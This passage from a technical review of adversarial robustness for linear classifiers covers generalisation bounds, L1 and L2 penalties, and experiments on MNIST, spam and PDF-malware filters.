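Khim and Loh also track how the budget raises the training loss. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), the rise is at most ε‖w‖₁ times the share of training examples whose worst-case margin is below 1. With n = 1,000, the budget adds only about 3% of εM₁ to the gap. It can therefore raise the test loss much more through the training loss than through the gap, unless nearly all training examples have a worst-case margin of at least 1.

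### Comparing L1 and L2 limits

For d = 784 pixels, n = 1,000 examples and ε = 0.1, the attack term in the theorem of Yin and colleagues is 0.1 × 28/31.6 × W = 0.089W under an L2 limit and 0.0032W under an L1 limit. The term is √784 = 28 times as large under the L2 limit, which looks like a strong case for the L1 penalty.

But at the same W, the L1 limit allows fewer weight vectors than the L2 limit. A vector of 784 equal weights with an L2 norm of 1 has an L1 norm of 28. The L1 limit must be W = 28 to allow this vector, which makes the attack term 28 × 0.0032 = 0.089, the same as under the L2 limit with W = 1. A vector with a single nonzero weight of 1 satisfies both limits at W = 1, so the L1 limit keeps its full advantage. The L1 limit therefore gives a better guarantee only if a classifier with concentrated weights fits the training data well. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri extend the comparison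 to attacks limited in other norms.

Yin and colleagues point out that the attacked complexity depends explicitly on the dimension d unless p = 1, while the clean complexity does not. However, the clean complexity does depend on the size of the inputs. If a typical coordinate has size r (as a root mean square), the clean complexity under an L2 limit is at most rW√(d/n). The attack raises this bound to (r + ε)W√(d/n), or (r + ε/2)W√(d/n) with the sharper constant. Adding more coordinates of the same typical size therefore makes both the clean part and the attack part grow like √d. The attack part grows alone only if the inputs keep the same Euclidean length as d grows.

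### From regularisation strength to a norm limit

These theorems limit the norm of the weights, while in practice one sets λ. A short argument connects the two. It is an elementary consequence of the definitions and not a published result. At w = 0 every margin is zero, attacked or not, so the average logistic loss is ln 2, or 0.69, and the penalty is zero. The trained weights minimise the loss plus the penalty, so their total is no higher than ln 2. The loss cannot be negative, which leaves at most ln 2 for the penalty:

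‖w‖₁ ≤ ln 2/λ with an L1 penalty, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ √(ln 2/λ) with an L2 penalty.

This holds for ordinary and for adversarial training, provided that the objective averages the loss over the examples. If it sums the loss, λ/n takes the place of λ. The limits depend only on λ, so they are fixed before training, as the theorems require. Putting them in place of W turns the attack terms into

ε ln 2/(λ√n) for the L1 penalty, and ε√(d ln 2/(λn)) for the L2 penalty.

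The table gives their values for d = 784, n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. These values are also the attack's contribution to the bound on the gap when we use Khim and Loh's constant and a loss that changes by at most 1 per unit of margin.

| λ | Limit on ‖w‖₁, L1 penalty | Attack term, L1 penalty | Limit on ‖w‖₂, L2 penalty | Attack term, L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 | 2.2 | 26 | 2.3 |
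| 0.01 | 69 | 0.22 | 8.3 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.022 | 2.6 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.0022 | 0.83 | 0.074 |

A tenfold increase in λ divides the attack term by 10 under the L1 penalty but only by about 3 under the L2 penalty. Keeping the term constant when ε doubles requires doubling λ under L1 and quadrupling it under L2. Because the same λ has a different effect under each penalty, the columns do not show which penalty gives the better classifier.

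The last row shows how easily strong regularisation can produce a small gap. If all pixel values lie between 0 and 1, moving a single weight away from zero lowers the average logistic loss by at most 0.5 per unit of weight. An L1 penalty adds λ per unit, so when λ is above 0.5, the penalty rises by more than the loss falls, and training sets every weight to zero. The loss is then 0.69 on every input, so the gap in loss is zero.

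The guarantees are weak at smaller λ. For pixel values between 0 and 1, a standard estimate bounds the clean complexity under an L1 limit by W√(2 ln(2d)/n), which is 0.12W here. At λ = 0.1, the clean part of the gap bound can therefore be as large as 1.7. Because the loss cannot exceed 1, a bound that large is uninformative even before the attack adds 0.022.

The Rademacher bound is weak partly because it covers every weight vector within the norm limit, including those that training would never choose. The trained classifier's gap may be far smaller than the worst classifier's. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) studies another kind of bound, which starts from randomly perturbed weights and then removes the randomness. For linear classifiers without an attack, this bound was tighter than the Rademacher bound at moderate norm limits and about equal at large ones.

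### More than two classes

With K classes, the limit W applies to the L_p norm of each class's weight vector. Yin and colleagues bound the adversarial error by the sum of three parts. The first is the share of training examples whose worst-case margin is at most γ. The second is a constant times

(WK/γ) × [ ε√K d^(1/q)/√n + (1/n) × the sum over classes of the average of ‖Σ s_i x_i‖_q ],

where each inner sum runs over the training examples of one class. The third is the same confidence term as before.

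The factor K appears because the proof bounds the complexity separately for each possible rival class and adds the results. The factor √K comes from splitting the random signs by class. A class with m examples contributes a term of order √m, and the K terms can add up to √(Kn). For ten digits, K√K is about 32. The attack term is still proportional to ε, and an L1 limit still removes its dependence on d.

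Khim and Loh's bound grows only linearly in K, but it uses a more pessimistic training loss. Their loss lets the attacker choose a separate perturbation for each class's score, though a real attacker must use one perturbation for all of them. It therefore lets the attacker cut the true class's lead over rival k by ε(‖w_y‖₁ + ‖w_k‖₁), whereas the exact amount is ε‖w_y − w_k‖₁.

Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, reduce the bound's dependence on the number of classes, K, to a logarithm. They cover the set of allowed perturbations with a fine grid and treat each training example shifted by each grid point as an additional example. This method also works for attacks that have no simple formula, such as small rotations. However, the number of grid points grows exponentially with d, which adds a factor of about √d to the bound. They find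 that the older bounds are better for linear classifiers under l-infinity attacks when K is below √d. This condition holds for MNIST, where K = 10 and √d = 28.

The gap can also shrink faster than 1/√n. For a smoothed version of the ramp loss, if the classifier has zero training loss even under attack, the bound on the gap falls like 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. A larger budget makes that condition harder to meet.

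### The VC dimension does not rise under attack

A different measure of complexity suggests that the attack does not make learning from a sample harder. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a set of classifiers is the largest number of points the set can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with a constant term, it is d + 1. In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) define an adversarial version as the largest number of labelled examples on which the classifiers can produce every pattern of success and failure under attack. They prove that it is still d + 1 for any budget and for attacks limited in any L_p norm with p ≥ 1.

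The proof rescales each classifier so that the dual norm of its weights is 1, which changes no prediction. An example's signed distance from the boundary, measured in the attacker's norm, is then a linear function of the d weights and the constant term. The possible lists of distances for n examples therefore lie in a space of at most d + 1 dimensions. The attack subtracts ε from every distance, and an example is still classified correctly if its distance stays positive. This subtraction shifts the space without adding a dimension, and a shifted space of at most d + 1 dimensions cannot contain every pattern of signs when n is larger than d + 1.

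The number of examples needed to come within κ of the best achievable adversarial error is therefore at most of order [d ln(d/κ) + ln(1/τ)]/κ², a bound that does not depend on ε. This independence from ε is special to linear classifiers. Cullina and colleagues construct another set of classifiers, each of which labels a single point of a d-dimensional grid as positive and all others as negative. The set's VC dimension is 1 without an attack, but at least d under an l-infinity attack with a budget of one grid step.

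The two results are compatible, since both are upper limits on the gap and the smaller one applies. The VC limit on the gap in 0-1 error is of order √(d/n), apart from a logarithmic factor, however large ε is. The Rademacher limit can be much smaller when the norms are small compared with γ, but it keeps rising with ε. Beyond some budget it exceeds the VC limit, and its further growth no longer affects the bound on the gap in 0-1 error. Yin and colleagues object that the VC result does not explain why robust learning is hard in practice, and that norm-based bounds are often tighter. With d = 784 and n = 1,000, √(d/n) is 0.89, so the VC limit is of little use at that sample size. Cullina and colleagues note that a stronger attacker raises the lowest error that any classifier in the set can reach, so performance can get worse even if the gap stays the same.

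### Does the gap itself have to widen?

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the lower bound in their theorem is on the complexity and not on the gap, so it does not prove that the gap must grow with ε. The distinction matters for linear classifiers because the attack subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin of every example, in training and on fresh data alike. The difference between the two average margins is therefore the same at every budget.

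The complexity still rises because n random signs seldom add up to zero, so even a constant can correlate with them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that the complexity also yields a slightly more complicated lower bound on the largest gap. The standard version of this bound first subtracts each function's mean, which removes ε‖w‖₁ for linear margins.

The shape of the logistic loss can widen the gap. The attack lowers every margin, moving them from the flat part of the loss to the steep part, where the same difference in margin makes a larger difference in loss. Suppose a classifier has overfitted, so that its margin is 2 on every training example but only 1 on every test example. The table shows how the gap in loss changes as the attack strengthens while the weights stay fixed.

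| Margin lost to the attack, ε‖w‖₁ | Training loss | Fresh loss | Gap in logistic loss | Gap in 0-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 100 points |
| 3 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 6 | 4.02 | 5.01 | 0.99 | 0 |

The gap in logistic loss widens with the budget and levels off at 1, the difference between the training and test margins. The gap in 0-1 error opens when the attack can flip the predictions on the test examples but not the training examples, and closes once it can flip both. With real data the margins vary, so the gap in 0-1 error would rise and fall gradually. Retraining with a different ε_train or λ would change the weights, and therefore both the difference in margins and the amount ε‖w‖₁ that the attack subtracts from each margin.

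## What have experiments on real data shown?

The bounds suggest that the adversarial generalisation gap widens with the budget ε and narrows when a penalty limits the L1 norm of the weights. Yin and colleagues used MNIST to test the effects of an L1 penalty and of dimension.

### The MNIST experiment with an L1 penalty

Yin and colleagues trained a linear classifier with ten weight vectors, one per digit, on only 1,000 images, because a small sample makes the gap easier to see. They minimised the average cross-entropy loss under attack plus λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The cross-entropy loss extends the logistic loss to several classes by adding a contribution from every rival class. At each step, they perturbed a small batch of images in the worst way for the current weights, then adjusted the weights to lower the loss on those images. They ran the training 10 times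 for each pair of ε and λ, each time with a new random sample of 1,000 images.

In slides that Yin and colleagues presented at ICML in 2019, the gap between accuracy on training images and accuracy on test images fell as the penalty λ rose from 0 to 0.001 and then 0.002. The perturbation budgets ranged from 0 to 0.03. The largest is about 8 of the 255 grey levels, roughly an eighth of the 0.25 used in the experiments on 3s and 7s.

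The attack in this experiment minimises the true digit's lead over its closest rival, which gives the exact adversarial error. It does not always give the largest cross-entropy, because the perturbation that most favours one rival may keep the scores of the other eight digits lower than they could be. Training may therefore have slightly understated the worst-case loss.

The experiment can test only the direction of the effect, because the bound is too loose to predict its size. At λ = 0.002, the penalty allows the absolute values of the weights to sum to as much as ln 10/0.002, or about 1,150. With that limit, a margin γ of 1 and ε = 0.03, the attack term in the ten-class bound is about 70, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The experiment also did not include an L2 penalty, so it cannot show whether the L1 norm was the right one to penalise. Later theory by Vilucchio and colleagues suggests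 that when data are scarce, the choice of norm matters more as perturbations grow.

Yin and colleagues also found that the gap shrank as λ increased in a four-layer neural network trained on all of MNIST. Networks can have much larger gaps on harder images. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, Tian (2025) shows a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, that has almost no adversarial error on its training images but 51.4% on test images. With ordinary training, the clean test error is only about 4%.

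### Larger images or a larger budget?

In their second experiment, Yin and colleagues set λ to zero and changed the size of the images, which originally had 784 pixels. To make 3,136-pixel versions, they replaced each pixel of value a with a 2×2 patch of pixels of value a/2. To make 196-pixel versions, they replaced each 2×2 patch with a single pixel whose value was the square root of the sum of the four squared values. Both changes preserve each image's Euclidean length. The gap grew with the number of pixels. The slides show results for budgets up to 0.015.

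In the theory, the attack term under an L2 limit is proportional to √d, which is 14, 28 and 56 for the three sizes, so it doubles at each step. The measured gap does not have to double, because part of it does not come from the attack and because the L2 norm of the weights can vary when λ = 0.

Enlarging the images has the same effect as doubling the budget. Suppose a pixel of value a has weight w. In the enlarged image, four pixels of value a/2 with weights w/2 still contribute 4 × (w/2) × (a/2) = wa, and the sum of their squared weights is still w². But the attacker can now move four pixels by ε each, which shifts the score by 2ε|w| instead of ε|w|. Training from zero weights with the same step sizes therefore gives equivalent classifiers for enlarged images under budget ε and original images under budget 2ε. So the wider gap at 3,136 pixels implies that on the original images the gap was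 wider at 2ε than at ε, as the bounds suggest. The step from 196 to 784 pixels is harder to interpret, because shrinking an image also discards detail and leaves fewer weights to overfit.

Another experiment on image size supports this reading. In *Adversarial Robustness of Linear Models*, Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity resized MNIST 3s and 7s to between 10×10 and 36×36 pixels without dimming the larger ones. They trained logistic regression with an L2 penalty and measured each image's Euclidean distance from the decision boundary, divided by √d. An l-infinity attacker needs a budget of at least this scaled distance to reach the boundary. Accuracy and average scaled distance were almost the same at every image size, so adding pixels did not make the classifier noticeably more fragile when each pixel kept its brightness relative to the budget.

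### A smaller gap can come with more errors

Yin and colleagues plot only the gap between the adversarial test error and the adversarial training error, so their plots don't show whether a penalty lowers the test error. Suppose that without a penalty the adversarial training error is 5% and the gap is 30 points, which makes the adversarial test error 35%. A penalty that narrows the gap to 20 points lowers the test error to 30% if the training error rises to 10%, but raises it to 40% if the training error rises to 20%.

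A large enough penalty eliminates the gap by keeping every weight at zero. With ten equally common classes and pixel values between 0 and 1, this happens for any λ above 0.09, by the same argument that gave 0.5 for two classes. All ten scores are then tied, so the classifier can only guess, and it is wrong about 90% of the time on both training and test images. Yin and colleagues' largest λ was 45 times smaller than this threshold, so the penalty did not force all their classifiers' weights to zero. But a milder penalty can also narrow the gap partly by worsening the fit to the training images.

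The procedure below measures the errors and the gap separately. It follows the design of Yin and colleagues, with additions to the choice of λ, the shared samples and the quantities recorded.

1. Choose a list of budgets ε and a list of strengths λ that includes zero. Keep MNIST's 10,000 test images for the final measurement, and set aside 10,000 of its 60,000 training images for choosing λ.
2. Draw 1,000 images from the remaining 50,000, and use the same draw for every pair of ε and λ.
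3. For each pair, start with all weights at zero. For every image in a small batch and every rival digit k, compute the attacked lead (w_y − w_k)·x − ε‖w_y − w_k‖₁. Find the rival with the smallest attacked lead and replace x with x − ε sign(w_y − w_k).
4. Take a gradient step of size η to lower the average cross-entropy on the perturbed batch. Then move every weight towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new batches, gradually reducing η, until the training objective stops falling.
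5. Record the clean error, which is the share of test images whose smallest lead without an attack is zero or less. Record the adversarial error, which is the share whose smallest attacked lead is zero or less. Compute the adversarial error on the 1,000 training images in the same way, and subtract it from the test figure to get the gap. Compute the adversarial error on the 10,000 images set aside in step 1 too.
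6. Repeat from step 2 ten times with fresh draws, and report the mean and standard deviation of each quantity.

To show that a penalty reduces errors, one would choose, for each ε, the λ with the lowest adversarial error on the validation images. The penalty has helped if the adversarial error on the test images is then lower than at λ = 0 by more than the variation between runs. The λ values tried should extend far enough for the error to start rising again, since otherwise the best value may lie outside their range.

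### Experiments that measure robustness directly

Galloway and colleagues tested classifiers on images of 3s and 7s, using perturbations of size ε = 0.25. With λ = 3.25 and random starting weights, the adversarial error was 43% under an L1 penalty and 64% under an L2 penalty, compared with 99% for the undefended classifier. The clean error was about 4% with either penalty. Raising the L1 penalty to λ = 32 lowered the adversarial error to 25%. A penalty can therefore reduce mistakes under attack, at least on this task and with perturbations this large.

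The values of λ are hard to interpret. If the loss is averaged over the examples and pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an L1 penalty with λ above 0.5 should set every weight to zero. Either these experiments scale λ differently, or training stopped before reaching the minimum.

Megyeri and colleagues varied the L2 penalty from 0 to 1 at each image size. The images' average distance from the boundary kept growing up to the strongest penalties, while accuracy tended to fall, by less than five points. Someone who tunes the penalty for accuracy alone would therefore choose one too weak for robustness. But a larger average distance does not necessarily mean a lower adversarial error, because the average can grow when images that were already safe move further from the boundary.

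They also found that the distance takes much longer to settle during training than accuracy does. If training stops once accuracy levels off, an apparent effect of the penalty may be partly due to differences in how far each run had progressed.

In *The Benefits of Adversarial Defence in Generalisation*, Oneto, Ridella and Anguita kept the limit on the weights fixed and varied the attack budget up to a Euclidean length of 3. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish 0 from 1 and 5 from 6, using 100 images per digit. As the budget rose, the training error increased, but their measure of complexity fell by more. This appears to contradict Yin and colleagues' theorem that an attack never reduces complexity.

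The two papers measure different things. Oneto and colleagues give the images random labels, let the attacker perturb the images against those labels, and measure how well a classifier can still fit them. A stronger attacker makes the labels harder to fit, so the measure falls. Without an attack, the measure is equivalent to the Rademacher complexity of the loss, but the equivalence fails under attack because the worst perturbation depends on the label. The fall therefore does not establish that the gap narrows as the budget grows.

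### Attacks on spam and malware filters

Real attackers may not be limited to small changes in every coordinate. A spammer, for example, would rather change a few words than alter every word slightly. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) tested two other kinds of attack. Their sparse attacks limit the sum of the absolute changes, which favours large changes to a few features. Their dense attacks limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

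They used three datasets:

| Task | Full dataset | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filtering | about 25,000 legitimate and 50,000 spam emails | presence or absence of 200 words |
| Malware in PDF files | about 5,500 legitimate and 6,000 malicious files | counts of 114 keywords |
| Handwritten 8s and 9s | MNIST images | 784 pixel values |

The experiment on each dataset used 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples (8s counted as legitimate and 9s as malicious), half for training and half for testing, and was repeated five times. The classifiers were linear support vector machines, each trained with one of five penalties: L1, L2, the largest absolute weight (the L-infinity norm), a mix of L1 and L2 called the elastic net, and a new "octagonal" mix of L1 and L-infinity.

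On spam and PDF files, where only sparse attacks were considered realistic, the L-infinity penalty was the most robust as the attacker changed more features. This agrees with the theory, because the L-infinity norm is the dual norm for attacks limited in their total change. The octagonal penalty gave reasonable protection while setting many more weights to zero.

In the PDF files, the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removing them might break the file. The attacker could therefore exploit only the weights that make a file look more legitimate when a keyword is added. This explains why the octagonal penalty did better than L2 on these files even though it spread the weights less evenly.

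For the digits, Demontis and colleagues show a single 9 altered to pass as an 8. The sparse attack had a total budget of 2,000 grey levels, enough to turn about eight pixels from black to white. The dense attack had a Euclidean budget of 250, or about nine levels per pixel if spread over the whole image. Classifiers trained with the L-infinity and octagonal penalties resisted the sparse attack better, and those trained with L2 and the elastic net resisted the dense one better. Demontis and colleagues did not test L-infinity attacks, for which the dual norm is L1. They tuned each penalty's strength for a combination of accuracy, even weights and zero weights, so the results compare kinds of penalty and do not show the effect of λ.

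Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, varied the strength of an L1 penalty and included l-infinity attacks. They trained logistic regression on MNIST 7s and 9s, on ransomware and on malicious PDF files, and searched for the smallest perturbation that changed each prediction. Their training method left many weights tiny but not exactly zero, so they set weights below a threshold to zero.

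On MNIST, a classifier that used only 10 of the 784 pixels required an average l-infinity perturbation 10 times as large as the full classifier did. (One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison.) Its accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points lower. For sparse attacks, the average perturbation needed was a third of that for the full classifier, consistent with the weakness of concentrated weights that Demontis and colleagues describe. Galloway and colleagues likewise found that changing a few pixels could reduce the accuracy of a classifier built to resist l-infinity attacks to chance.

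Bao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that using fewer features improves security against all three kinds of attack, because they measure a perturbation relative to the largest one possible with the features in use. By this measure, averaged over the three kinds of attack, a ransomware classifier with 10 of 232 features was about 3.5 times as secure as the full one, but it lost about 6 points of accuracy. But changing three words is no harder for a spammer when those words are a larger share of a shorter list, so the unadjusted distance is more relevant for sparse attacks. L-infinity distances need no such adjustment, so the tenfold increase on MNIST still holds.

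Whether the ten-pixel classifier makes fewer mistakes than the full classifier under an l-infinity attack still depends on the budget ε. At ε = 0, the full classifier's error rate is about 4.5 percentage points lower, and it must remain lower at very small budgets. The ten-pixel classifier can have the lower error rate only if the attack raises the full classifier's error rate by at least 4.5 points more than it raises the ten-pixel classifier's.

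## Does a stronger L2 penalty lower the adversarial error?

A stronger L2 penalty can lower the adversarial error, even when every training label is correct. The clearest evidence comes from adversarial training against l-infinity attacks in a setting with far more coordinates than training examples, where the correct label depends on only one coordinate. The hardest training examples determine the direction of the weights when the penalty is weak, but all the examples have similar influence when it is strong. With no penalty (λ = 0), training may have no finite solution.

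### Training without a penalty

With λ = 0, the outcome depends on whether any linear classifier can label the whole training set correctly under attack. Such a classifier needs a positive worst-case margin, y_i w·x_i − ε_train‖w‖₁, on every example i. Dividing by ‖w‖₁ turns this into a condition on the budget:

ε_train < max over w of min over i of y_i w·x_i / ‖w‖₁.

The right-hand side is the largest L1-normalised margin. This is the greatest distance, measured by the largest change in any coordinate, that a linear boundary can keep from every training example while classifying them all correctly.

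In a small example, four training inputs, each multiplied by its label so that all can be treated as positive, are (2, 0), (1.6, 0), (1.2, 0) and (0.4, 1). The weights (1, 0) have a smallest margin of 0.4 and an L1 norm of 1, so they classify all four correctly at any perturbation budget below 0.4. The weights (1, 0.8) have margins of 2, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.2 and an L1 norm of 1.8, so they do so at any budget below 1.2/1.8 ≈ 0.67. No other weights do better, so 0.67 is the threshold.

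Below the threshold, the loss has no minimum. If the weights fit every attacked example, doubling them doubles every worst-case margin and lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* for the exponential loss, e^(−margin), which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins. They also show that above the threshold, the loss has a single finite minimum. In that case, training against an l-infinity attack gives the same weights as clean training with an L1 penalty of some positive strength.

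If the budget ε_train is large enough, the trained weights are all zero. At w = 0 all examples have equal influence, so a small weight on a coordinate lowers the average loss only if that coordinate's average exceeds ε_train in absolute value. The average of the four examples is (1.3, 0.25), so the trained weights are all zero for budgets of 1.3 or more. For budgets between 0.67 and 1.3, they are finite but not all zero.

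Below the threshold, the weights keep growing under gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Their direction approaches that of the robust maximum-margin classifier, the weight vector with the smallest L2 norm that gives every training example a worst-case margin of at least 1. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues point out in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) that training with an L2 penalty leads to this same direction when λ tends to zero. Many classifiers fit the attacked data, and the L2 norm therefore determines which one training approaches, even at λ = 0.

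The training budget ε_train also affects the direction of the weights. Feng and Paudice show that, with a single training example, the robust maximum-margin weights are proportional to the input soft-thresholded by ε_train. With more examples, the weights approach the direction with the largest L1-normalised margin as ε_train rises to the threshold.

### Gradient descent reaches the limit slowly

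Li and colleagues proved that, under l-infinity attacks, the distance between the normalised weights and their limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(ln t), where t is the number of steps. Their proof needs step sizes that shrink exponentially with √d. Feng and Paudice later proved convergence for any constant step size and improved the rate to ln ln t / ln t.

A two-point example shows that this rate cannot be improved in general. The inputs are (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both have label +1, and ε_train = 1/4. The weights a and b stay positive after the first step, so the worst-case margins are a/4 and (a + b)/4. The attack exactly cancels the second coordinate of the first input, so b contributes nothing to the smaller margin, and the robust maximum-margin direction is (1, 0). But the second example always has a little loss left, so each step raises b slightly. In the long run, a grows like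 4 ln t and b like 4 ln ln t. With a step size of 1, the ratio b/a is still about 1/5 after a million steps and more than 1/10 after a trillion.

Adversarial training nevertheless produces *some* margin quickly. Once a classifier gets every attacked training example right, each example lies more than ε_train from the boundary. Charles, Rajput and colleagues (2019) show in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that gradient-based adversarial training reaches a large margin in polynomially many steps, whereas clean training may need exponentially many. For attacks limited in Euclidean length, Li and colleagues prove that the classifier's direction can converge at a rate of about 1/√T over T steps if the attack budget is close to the threshold.

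The loss can also behave worse than in clean training. On any fixed training set that stays separable under attack, it falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of steps. But Feng and Paudice prove that no single rate holds for all training sets. For any ε_train between 0 and 2 and any large enough number of steps T, they construct a one-example training set on which the loss after T steps exceeds a constant that depends only on ε_train, whatever the step size.

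That example has one strong coordinate equal to 2 and 16T⁴ weak coordinates equal to 1/(4T²), each smaller than the budget. With small steps, the weight on the strong coordinate has not grown enough by step T. With large steps of size η, the weights on the weak coordinates keep overshooting zero, and the attack exploits all of them. The strong coordinate adds at most 4ηT to the worst-case margin, while the weak ones together subtract at least ηε_trainT²/2. If training continues indefinitely, the loss rises infinitely often, whereas in clean training with a constant step size it eventually falls at every step.

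A run with λ = 0 that stops after a few thousand steps has therefore usually not reached the robust maximum-margin classifier. To measure that classifier's error, one has to compute the classifier directly.

### Fitting the attacked data perfectly can raise the error

Donhauser and colleagues generated n = 1,000 artificial training inputs with d = 8,000 coordinates, all independent and Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The label was the sign of the first coordinate, without noise, so the other 7,999 coordinates were irrelevant. They minimised the average logistic loss under l-infinity attacks with ε_train = 0.1, plus λ times the sum of squared weights. For λ tending to zero, they solved the optimisation problem that defines the robust maximum-margin classifier.

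The test used the same budget but counted only consistent perturbations, which here are those that leave the first coordinate unchanged. The true rule puts all its weight on that coordinate, so its adversarial error is zero under this test.

Once λ was low enough, the classifier labelled every attacked training example correctly. Lowering λ well beyond that point kept increasing the smallest worst-case margin on the training set, but also substantially raised both clean and adversarial error on fresh data.

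In the experiment, strengthening the L2 penalty does not make the classifier worse, because it also changes how much each training example counts in the loss relative to the others. One might expect it to do harm, since a perfect fit seems harmless without label noise, and a poor classifier under a small penalty then seems to be the fault of the preference for a small L2 norm.

### What the high-dimensional theorem predicts

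Theorem 4.1 of Donhauser and colleagues gives exact values for both errors in the proportional limit. The inputs and labels are as in the experiment, and the budget is ε = ε₀/√d for a constant ε₀. The errors depend on three numbers:

- ν₁, the weight on the first coordinate
- ν, the L2 norm of all the weights
- δ, the L1 norm of the other weights, divided by √d.

With overlap c = ν₁/ν and reach T = ε₀δ/ν, both errors follow the single-cloud formulas for a fixed classifier. The clean error tends to arccos(c)/π, and the boundary error tends to the same integral from 0 to T as before. The L1 norm in T includes only the irrelevant weights because the attack leaves the first coordinate unchanged. The theorem also gives the values of ν₁, ν and δ that training produces, which solve a min-max problem over six scalars for λ > 0 and over seven for the robust maximum-margin classifier.

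The theorem covers training with either consistent or unrestricted perturbations. Their effects on the margin differ by ε₀|w₁|/√d, which vanishes as d grows.

The conclusion that a positive λ is better comes from solving the theorem's equations numerically, not from the theorem itself. Donhauser and colleagues solved them for ε = 0.05 over a range of d/n and compared λ = 1 with λ tending to zero. The solutions predict a benefit from the penalty, and simulations with 1,000 examples followed the predicted curves. The equations were numerically unstable for small d/n.

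### Average margin or smallest margin?

Why would a weaker penalty give a worse direction? Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that it makes the weights denser, meaning that it raises ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂.

A strong penalty keeps the weights small, so all examples count about equally and training raises the average worst-case margin. If the penalty is weak, the weights can grow until the easy examples hardly count, and training then raises the smallest worst-case margin instead.

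The true rule scores well on the first measure and badly on the second. Its margin on an example is the size of the first coordinate, which averages 0.8, but the smallest margin among 1,000 examples is typically about 0.001. A classifier can raise the margins of these hard examples by putting weight on irrelevant coordinates that happen to match their labels. In 8,000 dimensions the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, so weight that raises the margin of one hard example barely changes the margins of the others. The classifier therefore needs a different pattern of irrelevant weights for each hard example, and these patterns add up to a dense vector.

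The four training examples from before show the same effect on a small scale. With ε_train = 0.3 and weights (1, 0), the fourth example, (0.4, 1), has a worst-case margin of only 0.1, while the other three have larger worst-case margins. Making the second weight slightly positive raises the fourth margin by 0.7 per unit of weight and lowers each of the others by 0.3. This reduces the average loss only if the fourth example has more than 30% of the total influence. Its share is 25% when all the margins are near zero, and grows as the weights grow. The second weight is exactly zero for λ above about 0.5 and positive for smaller λ. As λ tends to zero, the direction of the weights approaches (1, 0.8).

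The table compares the two directions, with the weights scaled to an L2 norm of 1. For the last two rows, we assume that the first coordinate alone determines the label and that new inputs are Gaussian. The attack has a budget of 0.3 and leaves the first coordinate unchanged.

| | λ above 0.5: direction (1, 0) | λ tending to zero: direction (1, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst-case margin in training | 0.10 | 0.52 |
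| Average worst-case margin in training | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ | 1 | 1.41 |
| Clean error | 0% | 21% |
| Adversarial error | 0% | 30% |

Simulations by Donhauser and colleagues with 8,000 coordinates show the same pattern. As λ fell, the smallest worst-case margin rose, the average one fell, and the weights became denser. The adversarial error closely followed the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. These results support the conjecture but do not prove it, because the theorem's equations are too complicated to show why the ratio changes.

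The strong-penalty end can be worked out by hand, although Donhauser and colleagues stop one step short of doing so. Near zero, the logistic loss is about ln 2 minus half the margin. Let m be the average of y_i x_i over the training set. Minimising the average loss plus λ‖w‖₂² one coordinate at a time gives

w_j = sign(m_j) × max(|m_j| − ε_train, 0) / (4λ).

This is soft thresholding of the average example. The same operation on the true means gives the best linear classifier for two Gaussian classes.

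In the experiment, the first coordinate of m is about 0.8. The other 7,999 contain only sampling noise with a standard deviation of 1/√1000 ≈ 0.03, so a threshold of 0.1 removes all but about 13 of them. Those 13 exceed the threshold by only 0.009 on average, compared with 0.7 for the first coordinate. A very strong penalty therefore gives a clean error of about 2% and an adversarial error of about 3%. The adversarial part of the training removes the irrelevant weights, and the L2 penalty helps by keeping the loss in the range where the average determines the weights.

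*Tight bounds for maximum ℓ₁-margin classifiers* (2022) gives a related result for noisy labels without an attack. It studies the classifier with the largest L1-normalised margin, which is also the limit of robust maximum-margin classifiers as ε_train approaches the threshold. When a constant fraction of the labels is wrong, this classifier's error falls only logarithmically. Classifiers that maximise the average margin under an L1 limit attain the best possible rate, which is of order 1/√n for a fixed number of relevant coordinates, apart from a factor of ln d. The penalty and the source of difficulty differ from those in Donhauser and colleagues' experiment, but in both cases the average margin is a better quantity to maximise than the smallest margin.

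### Early stopping, wrong labels and consistent perturbations

If the conjecture is right, other ways of avoiding the robust maximum-margin classifier should also lower the error. Donhauser and colleagues tried several.

They ran gradient descent from zero weights with λ = 0 for 500,000 steps. The step size began at 0.01 and doubled every 30,000 steps until step 300,000. Both errors were lower when they stopped the run early than when they let it converge. This fits the mechanism, since the weights are still small early in training. A proof for data without noise is missing.

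They also found that early stopping helped small neural networks trained to tell MNIST 1s from 3s. To make noise an unlikely explanation, they first trained three networks on all the images of these digits and discarded every image that any of the networks took more than 100 passes through the data to fit. New networks trained on 2,000 of the remaining images were still more accurate under attack at their best point during training than at the end.

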